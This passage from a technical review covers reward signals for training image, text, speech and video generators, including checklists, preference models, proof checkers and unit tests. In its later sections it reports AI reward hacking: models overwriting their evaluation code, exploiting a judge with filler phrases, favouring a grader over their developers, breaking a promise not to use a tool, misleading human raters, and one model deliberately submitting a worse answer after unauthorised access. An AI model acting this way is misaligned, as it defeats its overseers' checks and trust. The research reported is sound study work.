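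preference reward after veto = r − v × max(r, 0)

Here r is the preference reward, measured relative to the average image in the batch, and v is 1 if a detector finds a problem and 0 otherwise. The veto cancels a positive preference reward and leaves a negative one alone. The table shows its effect on four images, with invented rewards:

| Image | Before veto | After veto |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive, no garbled text | 1.0 | 1.0 |
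| Attractive, garbled text | 1.2 | 0 |
| Unattractive, no garbled text | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Unattractive, garbled text | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Before the veto, the attractive image with garbled text has the highest reward. Afterwards, the clean attractive image does. The two unattractive images still tie, so the generator gains nothing by making an unattractive image that merely avoids the detector. If the verdict were added to the reward instead, the clean unattractive image would score higher than the other, and training would push the model towards it.

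With Gemini as the judge, the model trained with the veto won 63.5% of comparisons with the untuned model, and the model trained with the added reward won 52.6%. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the figures were 56.7% and 47.3%. The veto's 10.9-point advantage over the added reward fell only slightly, to 9.6 points, on the separate set of prompts, which makes it one of the study's firmer results. The detectors needed a gate because photorealism is a fault only when the prompt asks for something else. Without the gate, the veto model's win rate fell to 55.9%.

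However, 63.5% is no better than the 64.2% the model had reached without any detectors. The veto changed which prompts the model failed on. The version without detectors clearly lost to the untuned model on 204 prompts and the version with detectors on 234, but only 92 prompts were in both groups. Ban and colleagues therefore averaged the weights of the two models and used the result, which won 66.0% of comparisons, as their final model.

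### What arena voters preferred

People judged only some of these models. Arena visitors voted blind between images from the tuned FLUX.2-dev and from other companies' models. The untuned model had an Elo rating of 1133, the 64.2% model reached 1190, and the final model reached 1202. The 69-point gain from the untuned to the final model is much larger than the margins of error on those two ratings, which were 13 to 14 points.

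An Elo difference implies a probability of winning a direct comparison:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

This makes it possible to compare the voters with the AI judges:

| Model | Gemini | GPT-5.4 | Implied by human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without detectors | 64.2% | 56.1% | 58% |
| Final, averaged model | 66.0% | 57.2% | 60% |

People preferred the tuned models, by a smaller margin than in Gemini's verdicts and a slightly larger one than in GPT-5.4's. The prompts may explain some of the difference. A filter had removed very short, obscure and non-English requests from the 1,000 test prompts, whereas arena visitors can enter any prompt.

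The votes show that the whole recipe works, but not how much the checklist or the preference model contributed, because visitors never voted on models trained with only one of them. The evidence for their separate contributions comes from AI judges, which often disagree with people about which of two images is better. *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on the Multimodal RewardBench 2 benchmark, whose judging instructions Ban and colleagues also used. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the image that people preferred 63.1% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

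Random mistakes by a judge pull scores towards 50%, so they can't explain a score as low as 36.6%, but a bias shared by both judges could. The checklist alone seems to have made FLUX.2-dev worse overall, since judges from two companies gave almost identical scores. The effect of the preference model alone is less clear, because Gemini's scores showed no change and GPT-5.4's showed a decline.

The human test also favoured the preference model because that model had learned from votes on the same website. The final voters probably shared the taste it was trained on. All six researchers work for Arena Intelligence, which runs the site. They trained each model only once and reported whichever of five checkpoints scored best on the test prompts, so differences of two or three points might disappear if the training were repeated. Nobody audited the checklist questions, so bad questions could explain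 some of the checklist's weakness.

A second generator, Ideogram-4, showed a similar pattern with smaller gains. Post-training damaged its ability to draw text, so every run included an extra text-reading reward. With Gemini as the judge, the version trained with the preference model but no checklist won 26.6% of comparisons with the untuned model. Adding the first checklist raised this to 40.1%, and adding the second raised it to 55.3%. In Arena votes, the version with both checklists gained about 20 rating points, which implies winning 53% of direct comparisons. The margin of error on the new rating was 13 points, so this gain is only just distinguishable from zero.

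### A generator trained by programs alone

Li and colleagues went further than a checklist and removed learned models from the reward. Instead, the pixel programs scored every image. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 3,000 updates on about 2.3 million of its own images of coloured circles, squares and triangles. The prompts were easy, with at most one relation between shapes.

Three annotators then compared the trained model with the untuned one on 200 prompts. Forty were prompts for coloured shapes, and the other 160 came from four existing collections of natural prompts. The annotators didn't know which model had made which image, and a tie counted as half a win. They also compared two models trained with GenEval 2's question-answering reward, one of which was trained on coloured shapes for half of its training.

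| Prompts | Shapes training vs no training | GenEval 2 plus shapes vs GenEval 2 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 93.3% | 89.2% |
| GenEval 2 | 78.8% | 62.9% |
| GenEval | 62.9% | 57.5% |
| Rendered text | 69.6% | 56.7% |
| DrawBench (varied prompts) | 75.0% | 57.5% |
| The four natural sets together | 71.6% | 58.6% |

The 95% intervals are 65.9% to 77.1% for the 71.6% figure and 52.6% to 64.6% for the 58.6% figure. Each of the three annotators preferred the shapes-trained model on every set of prompts. When neither of two annotators chose a tie, they agreed 83.8% of the time. Kappa among all three was lower, at 0.49, partly because it treats a tie as a third answer.

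This is the best evidence that a reward with no learned judgment can produce a model that people like better. Gains in automatic scores may explain the preference. The GenEval score rose from 0.62 to 0.73, mostly because the model improved at positions and counts, the skills that the shape prompts train. The model trained on GenEval 2 prompts, which name real objects, scored only 0.69. Text accuracy also rose, from 0.48 to 0.59, although no training prompt had asked for lettering. Better counting can't explain that, so the training may have helped the model draw clean outlines more generally.

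Training on shapes also affected how the images looked. For one DrawBench prompt, the model drew a vase as a flat shape without shading, and its average scores for aesthetics and on the preference model HPSv2.1 fell slightly. Adding the GenEval 2 reward brought the shading back. Annotators still preferred the shapes-trained model on three quarters of the DrawBench prompts, so on balance they seem to have accepted the flatter look.

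This seems to contradict the result for FLUX.2-dev, where training on a checklist alone made the images worse, but the two studies used different generators, rewards, training methods, prompts and judges. A reward that covers only a few of the things users want works best when the generator is worst at those things. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, from 2024, often gets counts and positions wrong, so correcting them can improve many images. FLUX.2-dev makes fewer such mistakes and has more visual quality to lose. Three of the four natural sets also test mainly objects, positions or text, while arena users ask for whole pictures.

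The second comparison is more relevant to developers who already use other rewards. The mixture raised the GenEval 2 score from 0.454 to 0.478 even though the model trained on half as many GenEval 2 prompts. People modestly preferred the mixture, and on three of the four natural sets the interval includes 50%. The annotators didn't judge any model trained with a preference model, so their choices can't show whether the shapes would be a good substitute for one.

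### What a text reader and a preference model each cost

Mao and colleagues asked twelve experts to compare images from different versions of Stable Diffusion 3. The experts chose the better image separately on aesthetics (appeal and composition), quality (freedom from distortions) and alignment with the prompt, rather than giving an overall preference. Each comparison between two models used 100 prompts, with three experts judging the images for each prompt.

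When Mao and colleagues trained the generator with *Flow-GRPO* and used a text reader as the reward, the experts rated its aesthetics and quality below those of the original model. The experts also rated its quality lower when the reward was PickScore, even though PickScore was trained on people's choices.

They then tried to repair each reward with reference images, which a stronger generator, Qwen-Image, had produced for the same prompts. For text, the new reward was

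reward = λ × text accuracy + (1 − λ) × similarity to the reference image

where λ sets the balance and CLIP measures the similarity. For PickScore, they retrained the preference model whenever it began to score the generator's images above the reference images.

| Reward | Automatic score, standard training | Automatic score, with references | Experts who preferred the version with references |
|---|---|---|---|
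| Text reader | 0.91 | 0.91 | 85.3% on aesthetics |
| PickScore | 22.82 | 22.78 | 70.0% on quality |

The two text-trained models had the same text accuracy, but the experts strongly preferred the look of one of them. A developer who measured only text accuracy would have missed this difference.

The repaired models kept some of the same weaknesses. Against the original Stable Diffusion 3, the text-trained model won 77.6% of comparisons on alignment but was slightly worse on aesthetics. The PickScore model won 72.6% on aesthetics but was worse on quality. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026) reports a similar loss of aesthetic quality from a text reward, but it used automatic scorers instead of people to measure the loss. Stopping training earlier preserved more quality but made the text less accurate.

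The standard version in the main comparison seems to have had no KL penalty, since Mao and colleagues list a version with the penalty separately. With the penalty, text accuracy reached only 80%, and they thought the images looked worse than those from their own method. The original *Flow-GRPO* experiments used the penalty on a closely related generator and reached 92% with little measured loss of quality. The expert ratings are therefore good evidence that people can see the damage, but weak evidence of how much damage a carefully tuned text reward would cause.

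### Can a learned reward teach accuracy?

So far, verifiers have been used for accuracy and preference models for appearance, but a learned reward model can also improve accuracy. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained ByteDance's Seedream 3.0 with such a model and had people check whether the images showed the key elements of 240 prompts. The score rose from 74.1 to 84.8 out of 100.

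The reward model compares a new image with a good earlier one for the same prompt. The reward is the probability it assigns to "yes" when asked whether the new image is better. Its instructions list criteria such as object consistency and text accuracy. It therefore falls somewhere between a checklist and an ordinary preference model, since it is learned but uses written criteria.

A reward model with one billion parameters raised the human score by only 0.8 points, while one with 26 billion raised it by 10.7. Wu and colleagues did not train a version using a detector or a text reader, so a verifier might have achieved as much with less computing. But the result shows that developers can improve accuracy, as people judge it, without writing a separate check for each requirement.

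### What developers do in practice

Most developers who describe their training in detail use both approaches. ByteDance's *MammothModa2* (2025) adds up six rewards, while *Mage-Flow* (2026) and *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) use different rewards for different prompts. The table also includes two systems from earlier sections.

| System | Rendered text | Objects and match with the prompt | Appearance |
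|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP3o-NEXT (Chen and colleagues) | Text reader | Detector | No reward |
| *MammothModa2* | Text reader | Detector and vision-language model | Preference model, aesthetic scorer and general model judge |
| *Mage-Flow* | Text reader | Model judge | Model judge with written criteria |
| *SenseNova-U1.5* | Text reader | Covered by the aesthetic reward | Aesthetic reward |
| Ideogram-4 (Ban and colleagues) | Vision-language model that transcribes the image | Checklists | Preference model |

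*Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) follows the same pattern. It uses a text reader for lettering, *Flow-GRPO*'s detector for objects, and HPSv2 and UnifiedReward for appearance.

All these systems check text in images automatically. *SenseNova-U1.5* explains that preference rewards aren't enough because a plausible image can still have missing, repeated or malformed letters. It also says that aesthetic quality is hard to capture with hand-written rules because it combines composition, style and people's broader preferences. Methods for checking objects vary more, and newer systems tend to use vision-language models where older ones used detectors.

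People made the choices that trained the preference models, but they don't score images during any of these training runs. In *Mage-Flow*, a general vision-language model judges appearance against written criteria, so the direct human contribution may be mostly those criteria. People have a more direct role in systems such as Qwen-Image and LongCat-Image, whose developers trained on pairs that annotators chose or scored.

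Developers also disagree about how to combine the rewards. *MammothModa2* uses a weighted sum, which requires someone to decide how much text accuracy is worth a given loss of beauty. *Mage-Flow* avoids that decision by labeling each prompt for exactly one scorer, and *SenseNova-U1.5* similarly alternates between text prompts and aesthetic prompts. The rewards then don't need matching scales, but the reward for a text prompt doesn't penalize an ugly image, so the aesthetic prompts have to correct for that. Ban and colleagues convert each reward to standard deviations from the batch average and add the results with equal weights, so that a reward doesn't dominate just because its numbers vary more.

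The rewards in such a mixture can still all miss the same flaws. Hong and colleagues found malformed objects even when they trained on a detector and a preference model together. Chen and colleagues think it is harder to design rewards that balance quality, accuracy and preference than to design the training algorithm.

The popularity of mixtures is weak evidence that people prefer the results, because technical reports rarely test the parts separately with human raters. Some also test a model with the scorer that trained it. For example, BLIP3o-NEXT scored 0.91 on GenEval after training on GenEval's reward. *MammothModa2*, which trained with GenEval as one of six rewards, scored 0.90 on position but only 0.63 on counting, so training on a check doesn't guarantee that the model learns what the check measures.

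## Does the same hold for text, speech and video?

An image verifier has to recognise objects before it can apply a rule to them. Text such as formal proofs and computer programs doesn't need that step, because it is already in a language that another program can check exactly. Text therefore has the most reliable verifiers, though it also has some weak ones. Speech and video are more like images, since a learned model must first work out which words were spoken or how an object moved.

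### What a proof checker settles

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks each proof. Unless the software has a bug, the kernel accepts a proof only if its steps establish the statement, so a model in training has no false positives to exploit.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a machine-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 17 million lines long, with no paper explaining it. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem has exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the whole proof. One checker took less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification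 files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), which is too short for a human referee to read the proof.

A critic, Nielsen, objected that the proof defines one of its geometric conditions as "True", so anything satisfies it, and concluded that the proof was empty. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, traced the 1,478,219 definitions, theorems and other items that the proof depends on and found the trivial condition among them. But a trivial step can't make a valid proof invalid. A proof that 5 = 2 + 3 is still valid if someone adds the line 2 = 2. Nielsen's observation is about what the steps mean, which the kernel doesn't check.

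The kernel also doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what people meant. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they also produced a certificate that the problem was impossible to prove or vacuously true. Many of the versions overlap, so these figures aren't error rates.

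Some of the errors come from Lean's arithmetic, in which 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers and 2/0 is also 0. Others are mistakes in translation. One problem concerned the smallest period of a pattern, and its formal version required that no smaller number be a period. That version always counted zero as a period, so nothing could meet the requirement. The theorem was then trivial to prove, because anything follows from contradictory assumptions.

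Such errors can make a prover look better or worse than it is. Harmonic's AI prover, Aristotle, solved a weaker version of Erdős Problem 124 than Erdős intended, and nobody had noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof. But when Ammanamanchi and colleagues repaired 20 problems that had been impossible to prove, one prover solved three of them and another solved two.

Software bugs are rarer, but provers do find them. Lean versions before 4.20.0 could report success for a proof that the kernel had never properly checked, and at least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's claimed proofs relied on this bug.

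AI models can help check the translation, but they are much less reliable than the kernel. On 92 problems chosen to test such checks, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the translation errors but raised about three false alarms for each real error. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a statement about the zeros of Fresnel integrals that passed a faithfulness check even though its assumptions contradicted each other. To catch such cases, the paper proposes replacing the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and rerunning the proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions are probably contradictory. This test detects empty theorems but not meaningful theorems about the wrong thing.

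Even a valid proof of the right statement may not give mathematicians what they want. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal accept that AI can now solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem almost always brought new ideas, which other mathematicians then simplified and taught. A machine can now produce the solution without that process. Cohn (2026) adds in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding can't be separated from usefulness, because people who lack understanding don't know which questions to ask.

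Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argues that standards of understanding have always changed, and that no individual can fully absorb some human proofs either, such as the classification of finite simple groups. Mathematicians could interpret machine proofs together, as they do with human ones. Both sides agree that understanding matters, and the kernel doesn't measure it. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Sanderson proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations" of results, which people would presumably have to judge.

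### Matching answers

Most training in mathematics uses a simpler verifier, which extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with an answer key. It is easy to run but often rejects correct answers that are written differently from the key, such as "0.5" instead of "1/2". *TinyV* (2025) examined 226,000 responses that such a checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. Most of these differed from the key only in language, formatting or notation.

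A verifier's settings matter as much as its method. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning and gave them to four configurations of widely used checkers. The strictest accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and the most lenient 95.2%. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

A language model can recognise equivalent answers more flexibly, but it also accepts more wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, collected error rates for several verifiers. A useful summary is

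J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0.

| Verifier | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

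The first two rows come from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The third comes from different tests with artificially altered answers, so it isn't directly comparable, but it shows that learned verifiers aren't always lenient.

If errors are random, J determines how fast a model learns. In one of the surveyed studies, Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the reward on 40% of questions, which lowers J to 0.2. Their model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed.

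Repeatable errors are much more dangerous, as in the earlier simplified model of image training. Egashira and colleagues (2026) deliberately altered a checker for arithmetic problems so that a wrong answer could earn a reward if the response contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. These experiments tested the effect more directly than the image studies, because the researchers planted each error and knew the right answers.

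The same thing happens with flaws that nobody planted. Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that language models used as judges sometimes approved a response consisting of a single colon or a phrase such as "Thought Process:". When a model was trained against one of these judges, 94% of its outputs became that phrase. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in mathematics, where model-based verifiers were more accurate on fixed tests but easier to exploit in training. It also found that rule-based checkers rejected more correct answers as the models being trained got stronger. GenEval showed the same pattern with newer image generators.

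False negatives do less damage, though they leave correct answers unrewarded. *TinyV* used a small model to re-check only the answers that the rules rejected, and Gupta and Joshi report that this raised average accuracy after training from 51.8% to 54.5%. Models can also adapt to a strict checker. When Egashira and colleagues used one that rejected answers in English, the model began to answer in Chinese.

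### Running tests and checking instructions

For computer programs, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Unlike answer matching, unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong outputs, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover. When researchers expanded the tests in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, 80-fold, measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%.

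Stricter tests aren't always more accurate. In MBPP, another coding benchmark, the original tests accepted 15.3% of programs that an extended set rejected, but only about half of a sample of these programs were wrong. Rajan (2026) found that 61.9% of the new tests language models wrote to close loopholes were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

A loophole that someone can find on purpose may not matter in training. Rajan's automated attacker found wrong solutions that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. But when Zhang (2026) trained a model for 800 steps on MBPP, whose tests let some wrong programs pass, the share of wrong programs that passed didn't grow. These false passes inflated the training reward by about eight points but had almost no effect on accuracy on new problems.

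The outcome is worse when a model can change the verifier. Wu and Tang (2026) let a model overwrite the code that evaluated its programs. It eventually did so in 99.9% of cases and legitimately solved only 1.2% of the problems. An image generator can't modify its object detector in this way, so this risk mainly applies to models that can edit files and run commands.

Tests can also accept outputs that are right for the wrong reason. Helff and colleagues (2026) studied logic problems in which a model should find a general rule that explains labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the labels came out right, and one model listed the labels instead of giving a general rule on up to 74% of the hard problems. Their remedy was to also test whether the rule still worked on an equivalent version of the problem.

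Instruction checks are programs that test explicit requests about a response's form, such as fewer than 100 words and no semicolons. Checks for those two requests have high agreement with people on them but very low coverage, since an empty response also passes.

Requests about content usually need a rubric and a language model to apply it. The survey describes a test of 18 such judges on difficult instruction-following criteria. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to criteria that people considered met and unmet, ranged from 56% to 85%. Guessing would score 50%.

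Training on rubrics for medical questions caused a problem similar to the one with image checklists. When Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) used a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that it credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, the share did not rise. But even with the strong judge, other AI judges that compared whole answers without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric left out things that make an answer good.

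Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) found that training with a judge that used a checklist produced better language models than training with specialised reward models, although the judge was less accurate on a standard test of reward models. As with images, accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor guide to training results.

### Learning to please the grader

Besides finding a verifier's mistakes by chance, a capable language model may learn to work out what the grader, the automatic process that scores it, will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which included no safety training.

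Ordinary tests can't detect the problem when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a model behaves the same way whichever one it follows. Højmark and colleagues therefore separated the two by fine-tuning one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies write code in the style the grader supposedly prefers, the model is giving the grader more weight than the leadership.

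They repeated this with three features of coding style and several pairs of authorities. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, whether it was paired with the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The results changed much less during training when the grader wasn't one of the two authorities, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to documents about authorities in general.

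A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 points to 78. The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a test that used only that condition would have made training look beneficial. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

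The trend was strong on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed on the other two. The beliefs were also artificial, and the results don't show how the released o3 behaves after safety training. Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in open-weight models that others had trained to cheat on tests. For one feature of coding style, that training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

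This adds to the evidence from images because the problem can arise even when the verifier is perfectly accurate. A model can learn to satisfy the verifier and then behave badly when it infers that the verifier rewards something else or that nobody is checking. Human raters wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since a model could learn to satisfy them too, but the study didn't compare them with the verifier.

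### Speech that is clear but flat

Developers can automatically check a speech generator, which turns text into a voice, by running the recording through a speech recogniser and comparing the transcript with the original text. The usual measure is the character error rate, which is the edit distance between the two, as for lettering in images, divided by the length of the original text. This measures whether the words are recognisable, but not prosody, the pattern of pitch, rhythm and emphasis. A friendly recording and a robotic one of the same sentence can therefore have identical transcripts.

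Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, tested what happens when training rewards only the transcript. They started with a Korean speech generator that they had already tuned on 18 hours of one call-centre speaker. Their reward was

reward = 1 / (0.6 / U_c + 0.4 / U_ℓ)

U_c is close to 1 when the character error rate is low, and U_ℓ is close to 1 when the recogniser assigns the correct text a high probability. A low score on either one reduces the reward more than it would in an ordinary weighted average. If U_c is 0.9 and U_ℓ is 0.5, for example, the reward is 0.68 rather than 0.74.

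Shin and colleagues also tried adding a reward for sounding like the target speaker. As an alternative to both, they trained the original generator directly on human choices with DPO, in three rounds of 200 pairs each. Then 27 people compared recordings without knowing which system made them and chose the one with more natural pitch and flow. The Elo ratings in the table come from their 596 votes.

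| Version | Character error rate | Elo rating from listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 2.90% | 1150 |
| Transcript reward | 2.20% | 754 |
| Transcript and speaker similarity | 42.63% | 879 |
| Human choices, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| Human choices, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
| Human choices, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |

The transcript reward worked as intended, giving the model the lowest error rate of any system in the study, but the model also had the lowest rating. The 396-point gap implies that listeners would prefer the original version in about 91% of direct comparisons. Pitch measurements confirmed that the voice had become more monotone. This is a clear case of neglect, because the reward never measured prosody and the model's prosody got worse.

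Adding speaker similarity as a second reward didn't solve the problem. The model produced very long recordings that often failed to end, which explains why the error rate rose so much. A voice can resemble a speaker's without matching its intonation, so the second reward didn't cover the missing intonation either.

Training on human choices avoided the flattening, but the ratings are weak evidence that it improved the generator. Only round 2 beat the version before training, by 40 rating points, which implies winning about 56% of comparisons. Each system took part in only about 130 comparisons on average, so chance could explain that lead. The experiment shows that a few hundred human choices can reduce some errors without destroying prosody, but it didn't test whether they can restore prosody that a transcript reward has removed, because DPO started from the original generator and not the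 flattened one.

Some parts of prosody may be easier to check automatically. *EmphTTS* (2026), which cites the same flattening, trains a speech generator with an added reward for emphasis. When a user marks the word to stress, the request specifies the correct emphasis, which meets one of the four conditions for a mechanical check. It is much harder to specify what makes a whole sentence sound natural.

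### Motion and physical law in video

A video verifier can check how things move as well as what they look like. For example, it can track an object from frame to frame and compare its motion with a law of physics. A freely falling ball should gain the same amount of speed in every interval. Measured speeds of 2, 4, 6 and 8 pixels per frame would fit this pattern, because the ball gains 2 each time. Speeds of 2, 4, 4 and 9 would not, because the ball gains 2, then 0, then 5.

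This invented example also shows how such a check could go wrong. A ball that hangs motionless in the air has a constant acceleration of zero, so it would pass a rule that required only constant acceleration. The rule can't require a particular number of pixels either, because the same fall covers fewer pixels when the camera is farther away. A moving camera also causes errors, even if the tracker works perfectly.

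*What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) trains video generators with rewards based on Newton's laws of motion. In a real-world test, it compared a fine-tuned version of the generator OpenSora with a version that had also trained on these rewards:

| Measure | Fine-tuned only | With physics rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Error in velocity | 2.449 | 2.389 |
| Error in acceleration | 18.42 | 18.17 |
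| Overlap of object shapes (1 is perfect) | 0.020 | 0.024 |

All three measures improved, but velocity errors fell by only 2.4% and acceleration errors by 1.4%. The overlap rose by almost 19% in relative terms but remained close to zero. An earlier method that rewarded accurate object outlines produced smaller gains on all three measures. The results therefore support physical rewards over that method, but they don't show that the generator had learned to simulate falling objects well.

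These measurements are all automatic, so they don't establish that viewers would prefer the videos or even notice the difference. Viewers might care more about a ball that changes shape than about a small error in its acceleration. A test like the one for speech would have people judge separately whether the motion looks plausible and which video they prefer.

### When people are the weaker judge

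In the speech study, listeners noticed a flaw that the verifier missed. But sometimes the verifier is right when people are wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), raters had limited time to judge computer programs and answers to questions. Training on a reward meant to reflect human approval taught the models to persuade raters that wrong answers were correct.

The researchers also trained models with a reward given only for answering a question correctly or writing a program that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the models had no incentive to explain their answers well, so raters often chose "unsure". A developer who judged this reward by its agreement with the raters would have undervalued it.

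Later work shows that AI judges can be fooled too. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues in which language models trained against a judge that reasons step by step learned to write answers that also fooled a stronger judge. One reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark scored by an AI judge. Models may also hide how they reached an answer. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score might look suspicious.

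In mathematics, formal checking and AI review have together found published mistakes. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) reports a proof in geometry that relies on results from earlier papers, which its Lean version takes as assumptions. An AI agent based on GPT-6 Astra spent several hours trying to derive something that shouldn't be provable or to find a counterexample to one of those results. It found problems with two of them. One was a false claim in the literature that the Lean version had reproduced correctly, and the other was a mismatch between the Lean version and its source. The Lean kernel couldn't have detected either problem by itself because it doesn't check assumptions.

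## What do verifiers save, and how many human labels do they still need?

Most of a verifier's potential savings are in training, because training needs far more scores than testing does. In the FLUX.2-dev run that Ban and colleagues describe, training required about 3.1 million answers, from 172,800 images with an average of 18.2 checklist questions each. Testing the run's five checkpoints took 10,000 verdicts, about 300 times fewer.

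### The price of a training run

The estimate below combines one published cost ratio with several assumptions. The ratio comes from *SAGE* (2026), which describes a system for grading search results. If one judgment by its small model, with eight billion parameters, costs 1 unit, a judgment by a large model costs 92 and one by a person at least 154. The assumptions are:

- A person answers one checklist question in 10 seconds and earns $15 an hour.
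- A hundred people work at the same time without pauses.
- The small model makes 10 million judgments a day, the low end of the "tens of millions" in *SAGE*.
- The cost ratios for search results also hold for images.
- Every checklist question gets one answer. In practice the dependency rule skips some questions, and the second checklist adds others.

| Who answers | Cost per answer | Cost of the run | Waiting time |
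|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.2 cents | $131,000 | 87 hours |
| Large model | 2.5 cents | $78,000 | – |
| Small model | 0.03 cents | $850 | 7.5 hours |

At these rates, the small model scores all 150 steps for slightly less than people would charge to score one. The large model saves only 40%, which is why the developers of the search system trained the small model to imitate it. The judge that Ban and colleagues used, Qwen3.6-27B, has more than three times as many parameters as the small model and also processes images, so its cost was probably between those in the last two rows.

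Human raters could skip the checklist and give each image one overall score. At 30 seconds per image, the run would take 1,440 hours of work and cost $21,600, still about 25 times the small model's price. The developer would also get one number per image instead of 18 answers.

The delay matters as much as the money, because the generator can't update until the scores arrive. A hundred people would take 35 minutes to score each step, and the small model about 3 minutes. Ban and colleagues trained on 32 processors, which would sit idle for about 2,800 processor-hours while people worked. If the raters worked eight-hour days, one run would take 11 working days. The study compared more than 20 trained versions, so running them one after another with human scoring would have taken most of a year.

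### The human work behind an automatic score

These prices cover only the scores themselves. People also did a good deal of work before and after training that doesn't appear in the cost per answer:

| Human work | Amount | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the boundaries in the pixel programs | 3,947 decisions | For new colours, shapes or relations |
| Votes for the Arena preference model | About 5 million | When tastes or generators change |
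| Checking which prompts are strict | 400 prompts, two people | For new kinds of prompts |
| Looking through a trained model's failures | 205 cases | After each main run |
| Checking GenEval on one more generator | 1,659 annotations | For each new generator |

The last figure is the 553 prompts that Kamath and colleagues used, with three raters for each image. If each annotation takes 20 seconds, since it covers two questions, the total is about nine hours of work. Audits take little work compared with training, even when developers repeat them for every generator.

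The preference model used five million votes, or 29 for every image in the FLUX.2-dev run, far more human judgments than people would have made by scoring that run directly. A developer who had to hire raters instead of relying on arena visitors would pay about $208,000 for those votes at the same rates, more than the $131,000 for having people answer the whole checklist. The developer would recover that cost only over many runs. A model using 100,000 votes could recover its cost much sooner, since the votes would cost about $4,200 and, in the earlier comparison, that number produced half or more of the gain in win rate.

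A verifier that takes 10,000 human labels to build and check recovers their cost after about 10,000 scores if it uses the small model, which saves almost the full price of a human judgment per score. A large model saves 40% of that price, so it needs about 25,000 scores.

Some of the apparent saving comes from checks that nobody did, such as an audit of the 182,230 faithfulness questions. At 10 seconds each, checking all of them would take about 500 hours. Checking a random sample of 400 would take just over an hour and would estimate the share of bad questions to within five percentage points.

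### Correcting a verifier's average with a few labels

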